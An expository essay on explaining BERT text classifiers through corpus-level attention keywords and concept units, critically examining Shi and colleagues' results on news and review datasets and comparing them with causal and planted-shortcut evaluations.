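Suppose a horror fan praises a film as "horrible in the best way" and the classifier labels the review as negative. The attention on "horrible" then counts towards the negative label, because the classifier gave that label when it attended to the word. Grouping by true labels would add this attention to the word's positive score, so the positive list would show what the classifier attends to in positive reviews, including those it misclassifies.

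The classifiers in these experiments label more than 90% of test documents correctly, so using predicted labels instead of true ones probably makes little difference to the keywords. The choice would matter more for a poor classifier, or for a good one on unfamiliar text. With predicted labels, the method can also produce keywords for an unlabelled corpus.

*An Interpretable and Uncertainty Aware Multi-Task Framework for Multi-Aspect Sentiment Analysis* (Shi, Wang and Reddy, 2020) presents a related method for reviews. Its classifier predicts a rating for each aspect of a product or service, such as the smell and taste of a beer or the punctuality of a doctor, and has separate attention weights for each aspect. According to *Novel Algorithms for Understanding Online Reviews* (2021), a dissertation that covers both methods, the keyword ranking for aspects is based on the corpus-level method.

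The ranking for aspects differs from the original in two ways. First, to find opinion words for a given rating, the formula appears to count each word only in reviews with that rating. This removes the middle factor, so a word that is equally common at every rating is not penalized. Second, the researchers filter the ranked words by part of speech, keeping nouns and names as keywords for an aspect, and adjectives, adverbs and verbs as keywords for an opinion. The filter deletes all punctuation, so the absence of punctuation from the list is no longer evidence that the classifier gave it little attention.

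### Keywords for news and reviews

Shi and colleagues tried the corpus-level method on three datasets. From Newsroom, a collection of 1.3 million news articles, they took 10,000 articles for each of five categories, using web addresses to determine the category. IMDB has 50,000 film reviews. For Beauty, they took 40,000 Amazon reviews of beauty products and converted the star ratings into equal numbers of positive and negative labels. They trained on 80% of each dataset. Texts average 827 tokens in Newsroom, 292 in IMDB and 91 in Beauty.

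The keywords come from BERT classifiers with two attention layers, whose weights combine into one weight per token. The table lists each label's six highest-scoring keywords in order.

| Dataset | Label | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Negative | worst, awful, terrible, bad, disappointed, boring |
| IMDB | Positive | 8, 7, excellent, loved, 9, enjoyable |
| Beauty | Negative | disappointed, nothing, unfortunately, made, not, waste |
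| Beauty | Positive | great, love, highly, amazing, pleased, perfect |
| Newsroom | Business | inc, corp, boston, massachusetts, economic, cambridge |
| Newsroom | Entertainment | singer, actress, actor, star, fox, comedian |
| Newsroom | Sports | quarterback, coach, basketball, baseball, soccer, nba |
| Newsroom | Health | dr, health, pediatric, obesity, cardiovascular, scientists |
| Newsroom | Technology | tech, cyber, electronics, wireless, lifestyle, silicon |

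Most of these words make sense, and hardly any punctuation reaches the top twenty for any label. The one exception is in an earlier version of the work, *Concept-based Abstraction-Aggregation Network for Interpretable Document Classification* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), where the twentieth Technology keyword is a special character. The later version prints only the other nineteen.

Some words are keywords for more than one label. "Makes" is in the top twenty for both negative and positive Beauty reviews, "company" for both Business and Technology, and "fox" for both Entertainment and Health. This is possible because a word that gets a lot of attention can lose half its score and still rank highly. So "makes" being on the negative list doesn't mean that it favours a negative label.

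The method also scores single tokens, which can hide the phrase that a word belongs to. The Technology list includes "silicon" and "francisco", presumably from "Silicon Valley" and "San Francisco". The keywords for negative Beauty reviews include "not" and "t", which probably comes from words like "didn't". Neither token shows what the reviewer was negating. A review saying a cream "did not work" and one saying it "did not irritate my skin" both add to the score for "not" if the classifier labels them both negative.

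Shi and colleagues describe the relation between the keywords and the predictions as causal, although the lists by themselves only show where attention went.

### What the keywords revealed about the data

The most useful keywords are the ones that seem unrelated to their label. For Business, "Boston" and "massachusetts" rank third and fourth, above "economic" and "financial", and the neighbouring cities of Cambridge and Somerville are also in the top twenty. When Shi and colleagues checked the articles, they found that many of the business stories came from *The Boston Globe*.

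Accuracy on the test set could not have exposed this problem. The test articles are a random tenth of the same collection, so about the same share of their business stories comes from the *Globe*, and a classifier that relies on the word "Boston" still scores well. The classifier might do worse on business news from a London paper, and it might label other stories about Boston as business news.

A single heat-map would have been much less informative. Shi and colleagues show one for an article about an advertising campaign launched by MFS Investment Management, a Boston money management firm. The most attended word is "boston", and other dark words are "investment", "economist", "marketing" and "com". Someone who saw only this heat-map could reasonably think the classifier had picked up a company's location, as one might expect in a business story.

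The article's text contains clues. It ends with a notice that the full story is available to subscribers of bostonglobe.com, which is the source of "com" and one of the three occurrences of "boston". But readers would have to be suspicious already to see why these clues matter. The corpus-level list shows that "boston" is among the strongest keywords for thousands of business articles, which is a good reason to check where the articles came from.

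Another problem is that "8" and "7" rank first and second among the keywords for positive film reviews, and "9" ranks fifth. The original ratings run from 1 to 10, and many reviewers include theirs in the text, as in "8 out of 10". The classifier can therefore predict the label from the rating without using the rest of the review. These numbers are good evidence for the label in this dataset, but a classifier that depends on them may do badly on reviews without ratings.

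"10" is not a keyword for positive reviews, probably because it is just as common in negative ones, where people write "3 out of 10". None of the twenty negative keywords is a number. The classifier could be giving less attention to low ratings, or digits such as "1" and "2" could have so many other uses that their high counts lower their scores. The reader can't tell which from the list, because it shows only the final score.

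Ribeiro and colleagues had found a similar flaw in their newsgroup classifier, but LIME explains one post at a time, so they had to count separately how often "Posting" occurred in each class. The keyword score already includes such a count. Neither method shows why a strange word is there, so both groups had to go back to the documents to find out.

### From films to beauty products

The same formula can compare two corpora. Shi and colleagues run the classifier on each corpus and add up the attention as before, but always divide by the word counts from the training corpus. A smaller corpus gives a smaller sum, so they multiply the score by the ratio of training documents to documents in the other corpus. For the IMDB test set, which has 5,000 reviews against 40,000 for training, the factor is 8.

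They found that the main keywords had similar scores in the training, development and test sets. They say this guarantees that the model performs very well on the test set, but the score doesn't use true labels. A random split puts similar texts into each set, so even a classifier that was usually wrong would have similar keyword scores in all of them.

A classifier trained on film reviews labelled 71% of Beauty reviews correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and classifiers trained on Beauty reviews, with attention on top of an LSTM or BERT, reached 92 to 94%. Shi and colleagues attribute the 71% to keywords that the two datasets share, such as "disappointed", which they say are the only ones the film classifier can rely on.

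The two lists do overlap a good deal:

| Label | Keywords in the top twenty for both IMDB and Beauty |
|---|---|
| Negative | worst, awful, terrible, bad, disappointed, disappointing, disappointment, waste, horrible |
| Positive | excellent, highly, wonderful, best, good, great |

The words missing from the film lists also make sense. Buyers of beauty products say that something "works" or did "nothing", and neither word is a top keyword for films. "Boring" and "hilarious" are of little use for judging beauty products.

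Still, this is weak evidence that the shared keywords account for the 71%. The classifier can use any word, not just the top twenty, and BERT learned something in pretraining about words that are rare in film reviews. A better test would be to delete the shared keywords from the Beauty reviews and see whether accuracy falls towards 50%.

### Two layers of attention

The keyword lists don't group related words. To sort keywords into "concepts", Shi and colleagues replace the usual attention layer with two layers, which they call an Abstraction-Aggregation Network.

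The lower layer has several attention units, each of which reads the whole document. Unit $k$ has a learned vector $g_k$, and scores each hidden state $h_t$ by multiplying the two vectors. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which the unit uses to average the hidden states:

$$\alpha_{k,t} = \frac{\exp(g_k \cdot h_t)}{\sum_\tau \exp(g_k \cdot h_\tau)}, \qquad v_k = \sum_t \alpha_{k,t}\, h_t$$

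Unlike additive attention, this score uses no matrix or tanh. Shi and colleagues use the simpler form because it measures how similar a hidden state is to $g_k$, so each unit acts like a cluster centred on $g_k$, and because it needs few parameters. BERT's hidden states have 768 entries, so ten units add 7,680 parameters to the model's 110 million.

The upper layer applies ordinary additive attention to the averages $v_k$. It gives each unit a weight $\beta_k$, and these weights also add up to 1. The document's vector is the weighted average of the units' vectors, which can be rewritten as a weighted average of the hidden states:

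$$\sum_k \beta_k v_k = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sum_k \beta_k\, \alpha_{k,t}$$

The combined weights $\alpha_t$ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can shade a heat-map or go into the keyword score like any other attention weights. Suppose that a network has two units with upper weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and reads a text of three words:

| Word | Weight in unit 1 | Weight in unit 2 | Combined weight |
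|---|---|---|---|
| coach | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| praised | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| nba | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.38 |

A heat-map would show two dark words. The separate columns also show that one unit picked out a role and the other a league.

Every unit here covers all the words of the document, so the upper layer selects among ten different summaries of the same text. In the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues, the lower layer takes one sentence at a time.

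### Keeping the units apart

This design allows all the units to attend to the same words. *Repulsive Attention* (2020) shows this in a sentence classifier with 30 attention heads on top of a BiLSTM. For one review, almost all the heads focused on the single word "amazing".

Shi and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{K} \lVert A^\top A - I \rVert_F$$

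Here $K$ is the number of units, each column of $A$ contains one unit's weights over the document, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

The entry of $A^\top A$ for two different units is the sum of the products of their weights, so it is large when they attend to the same positions. In the example with "coach" and "nba", it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. If both units had the weights of unit 1, it would be 0.66. The penalty is 0.27 with the original weights and 0.53 with identical weights, so training favours units that attend to different words.

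The entry for a unit with itself is the sum of its squared weights. The sum reaches 1 only if the unit puts all its weight on one position, so the penalty also makes each unit concentrate on few words. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) had introduced nearly the same penalty, with the norm squared and a coefficient to set its strength. It gives the same reasons, namely that units should not duplicate each other and that each should focus on a single aspect of the text.

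The penalty applies to one document at a time. It pushes units 1 and 2 to attend to different words from each other within a story, but doesn't make unit 1 attend to the same kind of word in every story. That consistency has to come from the vectors $g_k$, which are the same for all documents.

The upper layer can also learn to give one unit nearly all the weight, so that the others hardly affect the prediction and learn little that is useful. Shi and colleagues counter this with dropout, which randomly sets some of the upper weights to zero during training so that the classifier can't depend entirely on one unit. They use a rate of 2%, so with ten units, about 18% of training examples lose at least one unit. They warn against much higher rates, because the units would then learn to substitute for the dropped ones and become more alike.

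Without dropout, the upper layer collapsed. In Sports articles, one unit had a score of 0.82, and the next highest had 0.09. The dominant unit's keywords mixed positions, games and events, such as "quarterback", "hockey" and "olympic", and the other units' keywords didn't form clear groups either. The diversity penalty applies only to the lower layer, so it can't prevent the upper layer from relying on one unit, even when all ten are quite different.

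### Concepts in Business and Sports

A concept's score for a label is based on its upper weights. Shi and colleagues add up the weight of unit $k$ over all training documents with the predicted label $l$:

$$s(k,l) = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{train}}|} \sum_{d \in C_l} \beta_k^{d}$$

As printed, the formula divides by the total number of training documents. With five equally common labels, the ten scores for one label would then add up to about 0.2. The published scores add up to 0.945 for Business and 0.983 for Sports, so the actual divisor must have been close to the number of documents with that label. The choice of divisor doesn't affect the order of the concepts. Each score is roughly the average upper weight of a unit in articles with the label, and if all ten units had equal weights, each would score 0.1.

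To find a concept's keywords, they compute the keyword score with one unit's weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ in place of the combined weights. They then express a word's overall score as the sum of its scores in the ten concepts, each multiplied by the concept's own score. This is only an approximation. Suppose a label has two documents, and only unit 1 ever attends to "boston". In one document, the unit puts all its weight on the word and has an upper weight of 0.9. In the other, it attends elsewhere and has an upper weight of 0.1. The combined attention on "boston", summed over both documents, is 0.9, but multiplying the unit's total weight on the word, 1, by its average upper weight gives 0.5. The two calculations agree only if a unit's upper weight is unrelated to which words it attends to.

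The table shows the Newsroom classifier's concepts for two of its five labels. Both columns use the same units. BERT's tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces, and "##" marks a piece that continues a word.

| Unit | Business: score and leading keywords | Sports: score and leading keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.173: inc, corp, massachusetts, boston | 0.119: jr, n, j, fox, espn |
| 1 | 0.168: economy, retailer, company, startup | 0.176: quarterback, player, striker, champion |
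| 7 | 0.151: biotechnology, banking, tech, startup | 0.165: nhl, mets, soccer, nets |
| 6 | 0.124: economic, health, banking, finance | 0.147: tennis, sports, soccer, golf |
| 4 | 0.107: financial, economic, banking, auto | 0.139: baseball, basketball, nba, nfl |
| 9 | 0.086: boston, massachusetts, cambridge, washington | 0.060: philadelphia, indianapolis, boston, tampa |
| 5 | 0.056: mostly special characters, with itunes, inc | 0.055: punctuation, ##as, sides, newcomers |
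| 2 | 0.054: economist, executive, spokesman, analyst | 0.100: coach, manager, commissioner, boss |
| 3 | 0.026: mostly special characters and word pieces | 0.022: mostly punctuation and word pieces |
| 10 | 0.000: special characters, comment, insurance | 0.000: punctuation, finishes, bel, gymnastics |

Several units keep the same function across labels. Unit 9 finds places and unit 2 finds occupations, in Business as well as in Sports. Unit 8 finds company names and abbreviations. This consistency is the strongest evidence that the units have learned something general, because nobody gave the network labels for places or occupations.

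The units group keywords less neatly than the split into roles, games and leagues that Shi and colleagues had in mind. In Sports, players appear in unit 1 and coaches and managers in unit 2, while games and leagues appear together in units 7 and 4. Units 6 and 4 share five of their ten published Sports keywords, including "tennis" and "hockey". The diversity penalty allows this overlap because two units can attend to different words in every article and still collect similar words over the whole corpus. For example, one unit could attend to "tennis" and the other to "golf" in one article, then the reverse in the next.

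Shi and colleagues call the concepts of units 5, 3 and 10 meaningless. Together these units receive about 8% of the upper-layer weight for each label. They probably exist for the same reason as attention sinks, since a unit's weight must go somewhere even if the article contains nothing relevant to the unit. The penalty discourages units from sharing words, so punctuation is a suitable place for that weight. The upper layer can then give the unit almost no weight, as it does with unit 10.

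They also conclude that the meaningless concepts have the least influence. That is true for Sports, but in Business, the meaningless unit 5 scores slightly higher than unit 2, which captures occupations. In the article about MFS, unit 5 scores 0.103, with 96% of its weight on a single special character, while unit 4, which has most of its weight on "investment", scores only 0.047.

The keyword score removes punctuation from the lists by dividing by word counts, but the classifier may still use it. The complaint about attention to punctuation therefore applies to the network itself. The word "meaningless" also describes only the punctuation tokens, not the hidden states at their positions.

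The concept names also need some caution. Shi and colleagues chose them after looking at the keywords, so a person still has to interpret the result. They give "economist", the leading word of unit 2 in the MFS article, as an example of an occupation, but the word there refers to *The Economist*, one of the publications that will carry the firm's advertisements. The unit may not distinguish the word's two meanings, or the name "occupations" may not quite fit what it detects.

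The breakdown of this article separates two contributions to "Boston" that a heat-map adds together into one dark shade. "Boston" is the leading word in unit 8, together with "com", and the only word in unit 9. Shi and colleagues suggest that the word may matter both as part of company names, such as bostonglobe, and as a city.

*Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* extends the idea of grouping with Hint, a classifier that explains its predictions through a hierarchy of topics associated with each label. The paper justifies this approach by arguing that neural networks build up meaning from combinations of words, which a list of separate words or phrases can't reflect.

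### The cost in accuracy

Finding concepts requires training the classifier with both attention layers, so it matters whether this makes the predictions worse. The table compares the accuracy of classifiers with one attention layer and classifiers with the two-layer network that Shi and colleagues use for their explanations. Longformer is a pretrained transformer designed for long documents.

| Dataset | BERT: one layer / two layers | Longformer: one layer / two layers |
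|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 92.28 / 92.14 | 92.04 / 91.64 |
| IMDB | 92.60 / 92.14 | 93.74 / 92.86 |
| Beauty | 93.72 / 93.58 | 94.50 / 93.75 |

With BERT, accuracy falls by 0.14 to 0.46 percentage points. The test sets have 4,000 or 5,000 documents, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, and the true drop could be close to zero. Accuracy falls more with Longformer, by up to 0.88 points on film reviews. Shi and colleagues say that the two-layer network doesn't significantly lower accuracy, which fits the BERT results better than the Longformer results.

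Changing the number of units or the dropout rate makes little difference on Newsroom and Beauty. On film reviews, the largest loss is 1.1 points with BERT and 1.6 with Longformer, both with ten units and 10% dropout.

Dropout doesn't seem to reduce accuracy at the low rate of 2% that Shi and colleagues chose. In the earlier version of the work, they also report BERT with ten units and no dropout, which reached 92.04 on Newsroom, 92.14 on IMDB and 92.52 on Beauty. With dropout, accuracy was the same on IMDB and higher on the other two. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have had little warning that the units had collapsed onto one concept.

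Someone who needs only the keyword lists does not have to retrain the classifier, because the keyword score works with the weights of an ordinary attention layer. One run over the training documents is enough to compute the scores for every word and label.

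## Do corpus-level keywords explain the model's predictions?

A list of sensible keywords may still explain poorly how a classifier works, so Shi and colleagues test their lists. They build a much simpler classifier that uses only the keyword scores, and count how often it gives a test document the same label as the neural network does.

### Predicting the label from five words

The simple classifier reads only the five words in each test document that get the most attention from the neural network. For each label, it adds a constant $\lambda$ to the keyword score of each word and multiplies the results:

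$$S(l \mid d) = \prod_{w \in d'} \big(s(w,l) + \lambda\big)$$

Here $d'$ is the set of five words, and the label with the largest product is chosen. The constant was 1.0 for the reviews and 1.2 for the news articles. For this test, Shi and colleagues also recomputed the keyword scores from only the five most attended words in each training document.

Suppose that the five words of a film review have these hypothetical scores:

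| Word | Negative score | Positive score |
|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| boring | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| great | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| plot | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| music | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With $\lambda$ = 1, the negative product is 1.20 × 1.12 × 1.03 × 1.02 × 1.01 = 1.43, and the positive product is 1.17. The simple classifier labels the review negative. If the neural network does the same, the two are consistent on this review.

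Shi and colleagues call this a Naïve Bayes classifier, after a standard method that multiplies the probabilities of a document's words. In the standard method, only the ratio between a word's probabilities matters, so a rare word can count as much as a common one. Adding 1 to every score gives low-scoring words little effect, even when the ratio between their scores is large. A word that scores 0.20 for negative and 0.02 for positive shifts the balance by 18%, while one that scores 0.002 and 0.0002 shifts it by less than 0.2%. When the scores are small, the predicted label is nearly always the one with the largest sum of keyword scores (0.38 against 0.16 in the example), so a few strong keywords determine the prediction.

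### Agreement and errors

The table gives the results for BERT with an ordinary attention layer and with the two-layer network that finds concepts. The last column follows from the other three.

| Classifier and dataset | Agreement | Network's errors where they agree | Network's errors where they disagree | Share of all errors found in the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, Newsroom | 83.96% | 4.72% | 21.59% | 47% |
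| One layer, IMDB | 86.02% | 5.81% | 17.17% | 32% |
| One layer, Beauty | 85.45% | 4.56% | 16.30% | 38% |
| Two layers, Newsroom | 84.36% | 5.57% | 20.20% | 40% |
| Two layers, IMDB | 85.46% | 5.05% | 21.18% | 42% |
| Two layers, Beauty | 84.72% | 4.51% | 16.04% | 39% |

The two classifiers agree on 84 to 86% of documents. Shi and colleagues conclude that the keywords are important to the predictions.

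They also suggest using disagreement between the classifiers as a sign that a prediction is uncertain. With the ordinary attention layer, the classifiers disagree on 699 of the 5,000 IMDB test reviews, and BERT is wrong on 120 of these. They agree on the other 4,301, and BERT is wrong on 250 of those. So the 14% of reviews on which the classifiers disagree contain 120 of BERT's 370 errors, or about a third. A random sample of 699 reviews would contain about 52 errors.

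That makes disagreement a useful but limited warning. Someone who rechecked all 699 reviews would find that BERT had been right about 579 of them, and would still miss two thirds of its errors. BERT also gives a probability with each label, which can serve as a warning too, but Shi and colleagues don't compare the two warnings. Mixed reviews probably produce both disagreement and middling probabilities, so rechecking the 699 least confident predictions might find just as many errors without any keywords.

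### Agreement without attention

Two classifiers can agree simply because both are usually right. BERT is right on 92.6% of the IMDB reviews. The simple classifier is right on the 4,051 reviews that both classify correctly and, because there are only two labels, on the 120 where it disagrees with BERT and BERT is wrong. That makes 4,171 reviews, or 83.4%. If the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.926 × 0.834 + 0.074 × 0.166 = 78% of the reviews. They actually agree on 86%, but most of this agreement requires no special link between the keywords and BERT.

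BERT's errors are more informative, because there its predictions differ from the correct labels. The simple classifier repeats BERT's wrong label on 250 of the 370 reviews that BERT misclassifies (68%), although it is wrong on only 12.5% of the reviews that BERT gets right. The keywords may capture something particular to BERT, or the 250 reviews may be ones that would mislead any classifier based on words, such as negative reviews full of praise for the actors.

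A classifier based on plain word counts would help to separate these explanations. It could use the keyword score without attention, which is the number of times a word occurs under a predicted label, divided by the word's smoothed total count. "Awful" would still score much higher for negative reviews than for positive ones. If this classifier agreed with BERT about as often as the attention-based version does, and repeated as many of BERT's errors, attention would add little. Shi and colleagues report neither this baseline nor one that uses five random words from each document.

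Attention also affects both sides of their comparison, since it chooses the five words and determines their scores. The test can therefore succeed even when attention is misleading. In Bai and colleagues' experiment with four meaningless letters, for example, "A" would become the top positive keyword, and the simple classifier would probably agree with the network on most reviews, even though the network got the sentiment from other words.

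Disagreement between the two models is not firm evidence against the keywords either. If a reviewer writes that a film is "not good and not funny", the simple classifier counts "good" and "funny" towards a positive label. BERT can also rely on those words while accounting for the "not" before each.

Shi and colleagues show that one can often predict BERT's label from the keywords. They call this relation causal, but their test doesn't establish that. People who write "8 out of 10" probably also write "superb" and "loved", so the "8" would predict a positive label even if deleting it didn't change BERT's prediction. Testing whether the "8" affects the prediction requires deleting it and running BERT again.

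### Noise and systematic error

Pooling attention over a corpus does remove one kind of error. Suppose that the attention weight of a word in document $d$ is

$$a_d = r + b + \varepsilon_d$$

where $r$ is the weight that the word deserves, $b$ is an error that recurs in every document, and $\varepsilon_d$ is a random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average over $n$ documents is $r + b$ plus a random error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. More documents make the last part as small as one likes and leave $b$ as it was.

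For example, suppose that 1,000 reviews contain "waste of time", and that the encoder regularly stores the evidence from "waste" at the position of "time". Suppose also that attention on "time" averages 0.4 across these reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single heat-map might show "time" as dark or pale, but the average has a standard error of only about 0.006. Averaging therefore gives a precise estimate of the attention on "time", but that attention still reflects evidence from "waste".

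Attention weights do not show whether a word pushed the classifier towards a label or away from it, but pooling them across a corpus makes this less of a problem. In a negative review that praises the music, attention on "great" counts towards the negative label even if the word pushed the other way. But "great" occurs more often in reviews that the classifier labels positive, so its positive score will usually be higher. The pooled scores depend on the labels of the reviews a word appears in, so they are misleading when those labels don't match the word's effect. For example, a neutral word that mostly occurs in complaints looks negative.

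Even pooled scores that have a sign can get the direction wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the SHAP scores of 116 features from a language model with the effect of changing each feature. The features were extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into simpler parts. For a linear model, the size of the SHAP scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effects, but their direction correlated at −0.05 with the direction of the effects, which is not distinguishable from zero. The linear model's own weights did better on direction, at 0.41. Because the study tested SHAP scores on features of hidden states, it is only indirect evidence about attention and words.

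Pooling over documents is a good answer to Jain and Wallace's counterexamples, in which they changed the weights one document at a time. But pooling can't average out a difference between classifiers, so it doesn't answer Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose adversaries learned to attend elsewhere in every document. Their film-review adversary gives almost the same predictions as the original classifier, but its keyword lists would probably look quite different.

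### Changing a word throughout the corpus

The most direct test of a keyword is to remove it from every document that contains it and average the change in the prediction:

$$\Delta(w,l) = \frac{1}{|D_w|} \sum_{d \in D_w} \big[\, p(l \mid d) - p(l \mid d_{-w}) \,\big]$$

$D_w$ is the set of documents that contain $w$, and $d_{-w}$ is document $d$ with $w$ deleted or replaced. If "boston" matters for business stories, replacing it with another city's name should lower the probability of Business. Running the same test on words of similar frequency outside the keyword list would show whether the list is better than chance. Li and colleagues had already averaged deletion scores for words such as "best", though with respect to the correct answer. Shi and colleagues don't report such a test for their keywords.

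An average near zero can hide large effects that cancel out. For example, "not" supports a negative label in "not good" and a positive one in "not bad". One should therefore also average the absolute size of the changes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which studies whether language models explain their answers faithfully, deals with this problem. Its method replaces or removes one concept at a time in each question, then fits a single statistical model to the answers for the whole dataset. The model lets the direction of an effect differ between questions.

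Deleting words also creates odd texts, and it can miss keywords that duplicate each other's evidence. Paul (2017), in *Feature Selection as Causal Inference*, compares real texts instead. For each word, a logistic regression estimates how likely a document is to contain it, given the document's other words. Paul pairs each document that contains the word with one that doesn't but was about equally likely to, and compares their labels. This imitates an experiment that assigns the word to documents at random.

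In the doctor reviews Paul studied, "said" correlated more strongly with negative sentiment than "horrible" did. Patients tended to use "said" when describing their dealings with office staff, and these descriptions were mostly complaints. The word ranked fifth by an ordinary chi-squared test of association and tenth after matching. The drop is in the right direction but too small, because a neutral word should not be in the top ten.

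Paul then trained sentiment classifiers on the highest-ranked words from each method and averaged their F1 scores over different numbers of words. Matching raised the average by 0.021 on reviews from the same domain and by 0.053 on reviews from another domain. Most of the gain on the other domain came from classifiers trained on film reviews.

However, the formula has a problem. McNemar's test, the usual test for matched pairs, computes $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, where $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the document with the word is negative and $c$ is the number in which only the document without it is negative. Paul's printed version instead uses the number of negative documents with the word for $b$ and the number of positive documents without it for $c$. With 100 pairs in which half the documents without the word are positive, a word with 90 negative documents scores 11.4, but an equally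 strong positive word, with 10 negative documents, scores 26.7. Paul reports that the top words for film reviews were mostly positive, which held back the classifiers that used few words. If the program followed the printed formula, that may be why positive words dominated.

Paul's method uses the true label as its outcome, so it estimates how words relate to sentiment, regardless of how a classifier uses them. Using predicted labels instead would make it a test of the classifier, and its word ranking could then be compared with the keyword scores. But matching is mainly useful when an experiment is impossible, such as having a patient write the same review again without "said". Anyone with the classifier can test the word's effect on a prediction directly by deleting it and running the classifier again.

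### Reviews with edited content

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had people rewrite restaurant reviews, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping the rest the same. For example, someone might change the description of the lobster from excellent to terrible but still describe the waiter as rude. The researchers began with 2,299 reviews and ended with 15,089 texts, each rated by five people.

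The aspect's effect on a prediction is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two versions. Averaging these differences gives the aspect's average effect across the corpus. When the food changed from bad to good, BERT's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84 stars for people's ratings. For service, BERT's rating rose by 1.42 stars and people's by only 0.98. A good explanation of BERT should reveal that it gives service more weight than people do, but keywords based on true labels could not reveal this.

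Abraham and colleagues used the measured effects to compare explanation methods. Their baseline finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the classifier's output for it. Almost none of the more elaborate methods did better than this baseline on any measure, and none beat it overall. The method most like the keyword score takes the average prediction for reviews with, for example, good food and subtracts the average for reviews with bad food. It also did worse than the baseline, partly because it gives the same estimate for every review and was judged against the effects in individual reviews.

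Human editors can only approximate the review that someone would have written after a different meal. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates texts from an explicit causal model. For a CV, the causal model specifies how the candidate's characteristics depend on one another, and a language model writes the text from them. To see the effect of one characteristic, the researchers change it, work out what else changes as a result, and generate the text again with everything else fixed. The other two datasets concern disease and workplace violence.

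They tested explanation methods on five classifiers and language models. The best methods again matched texts with similar ones, using hidden states from a model fine-tuned on the same data, but they still left much room for improvement. The exact effects are known only because all the texts are synthetic.

*LIBERTy* also introduces *order-faithfulness*, which checks whether an explanation ranks two changes in the same order as their measured effects. This measure would suit keywords because it doesn't require scores to be in units of probability, and keyword scores aren't. Toker and colleagues distinguish explanations of one prediction, which should match the effect in that text, from explanations of a whole corpus, which should match the average effect. To use the benchmark for keywords, someone would have to add up the scores of the words that express each concept.

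### Planted shortcuts

Another approach is to train a classifier on data with a known clue and check whether the explanation identifies it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) enlarge real datasets by 20% with artificial examples in which special tokens determine the label. The clue may be a single token, a token that counts only if a second one is present, or two tokens whose order decides the label.

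They then verify that the classifier uses the clue by requiring it to label nearly all of a separate set of artificial examples correctly. A classifier trained only on the original data gets 50% of them right. The table shows the proportion of planted tokens that each attribution method ranked at the top for IMDB reviews, when the clue was a single token, a token in context, or an ordered pair.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
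|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 |
| Gradient × word vector | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients (best reference input for each model) | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 |

Most methods easily find a single token, but this is a poor guide to how well they will find two. The size of the gradient works well for BERT and badly for the LSTM, so a method has to pass the test on the kind of classifier people will use it for.

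Bastings and colleagues did not test attention or pooled keywords. The ordered pair would be hard for any keyword list to capture. Each token occurs equally often under both labels, so word counts can't distinguish the labels, and a keyword list can't show which token came first.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They gave beer reviews random labels, so that nothing in the original text could predict them. Then they changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A BiLSTM classifier with attention learned to label over 97% of test reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles.

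Articles were the only words that mattered, but they received 8.6% of the attention across the test set, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. Averaging over 1,000 reviews therefore did not make them stand out.

They also tried reviews in which only the articles in one half depended on the label. In the other half, the articles were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The table gives the average share of attention over 11 training runs, with the share of words in brackets.

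| Articles that determine the label | Useful articles | Useless articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% (7.9%) | – |
| First half | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) |
| Second half | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) |

When the clue was in the second half, the useless articles got as much attention as the useful ones. When it was in the first half, the share of attention on useful articles had a standard deviation of 25.7 points between runs. In one run, attention picked out the useful articles almost perfectly, but in others it didn't. A developer who trained the classifier only once could not tell which kind of run it was.

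The keyword score might do better than attention alone on the simplest version of this dataset. "The" occurs only in positive reviews, so it keeps its whole score, while a word that is equally common under both labels loses half. With 1.3 times the average attention, "the" would outrank any such word that gets less than 2.6 times the average. But this improvement comes from the word counts, and a score that ignored attention would also put "the" near the top.

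Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any explanation method on a classifier known to use a certain feature before relying on the method for the real classifier. For keywords, this would mean planting a clue in the training data, training the classifier, and checking whether the clue appears in the keyword list.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) offer a more realistic dataset for such a trial in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They put one actor's name into a few positive film reviews and another's into a few negative ones, trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews, and swapped names in about 10,000 test reviews. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original name to 54.3% with the "negative" actor's name. On negative reviews, it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the "positive" actor's name. When 1% of the training reviews contained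 the names, the classifier mislabelled every test review that contained the misleading name.

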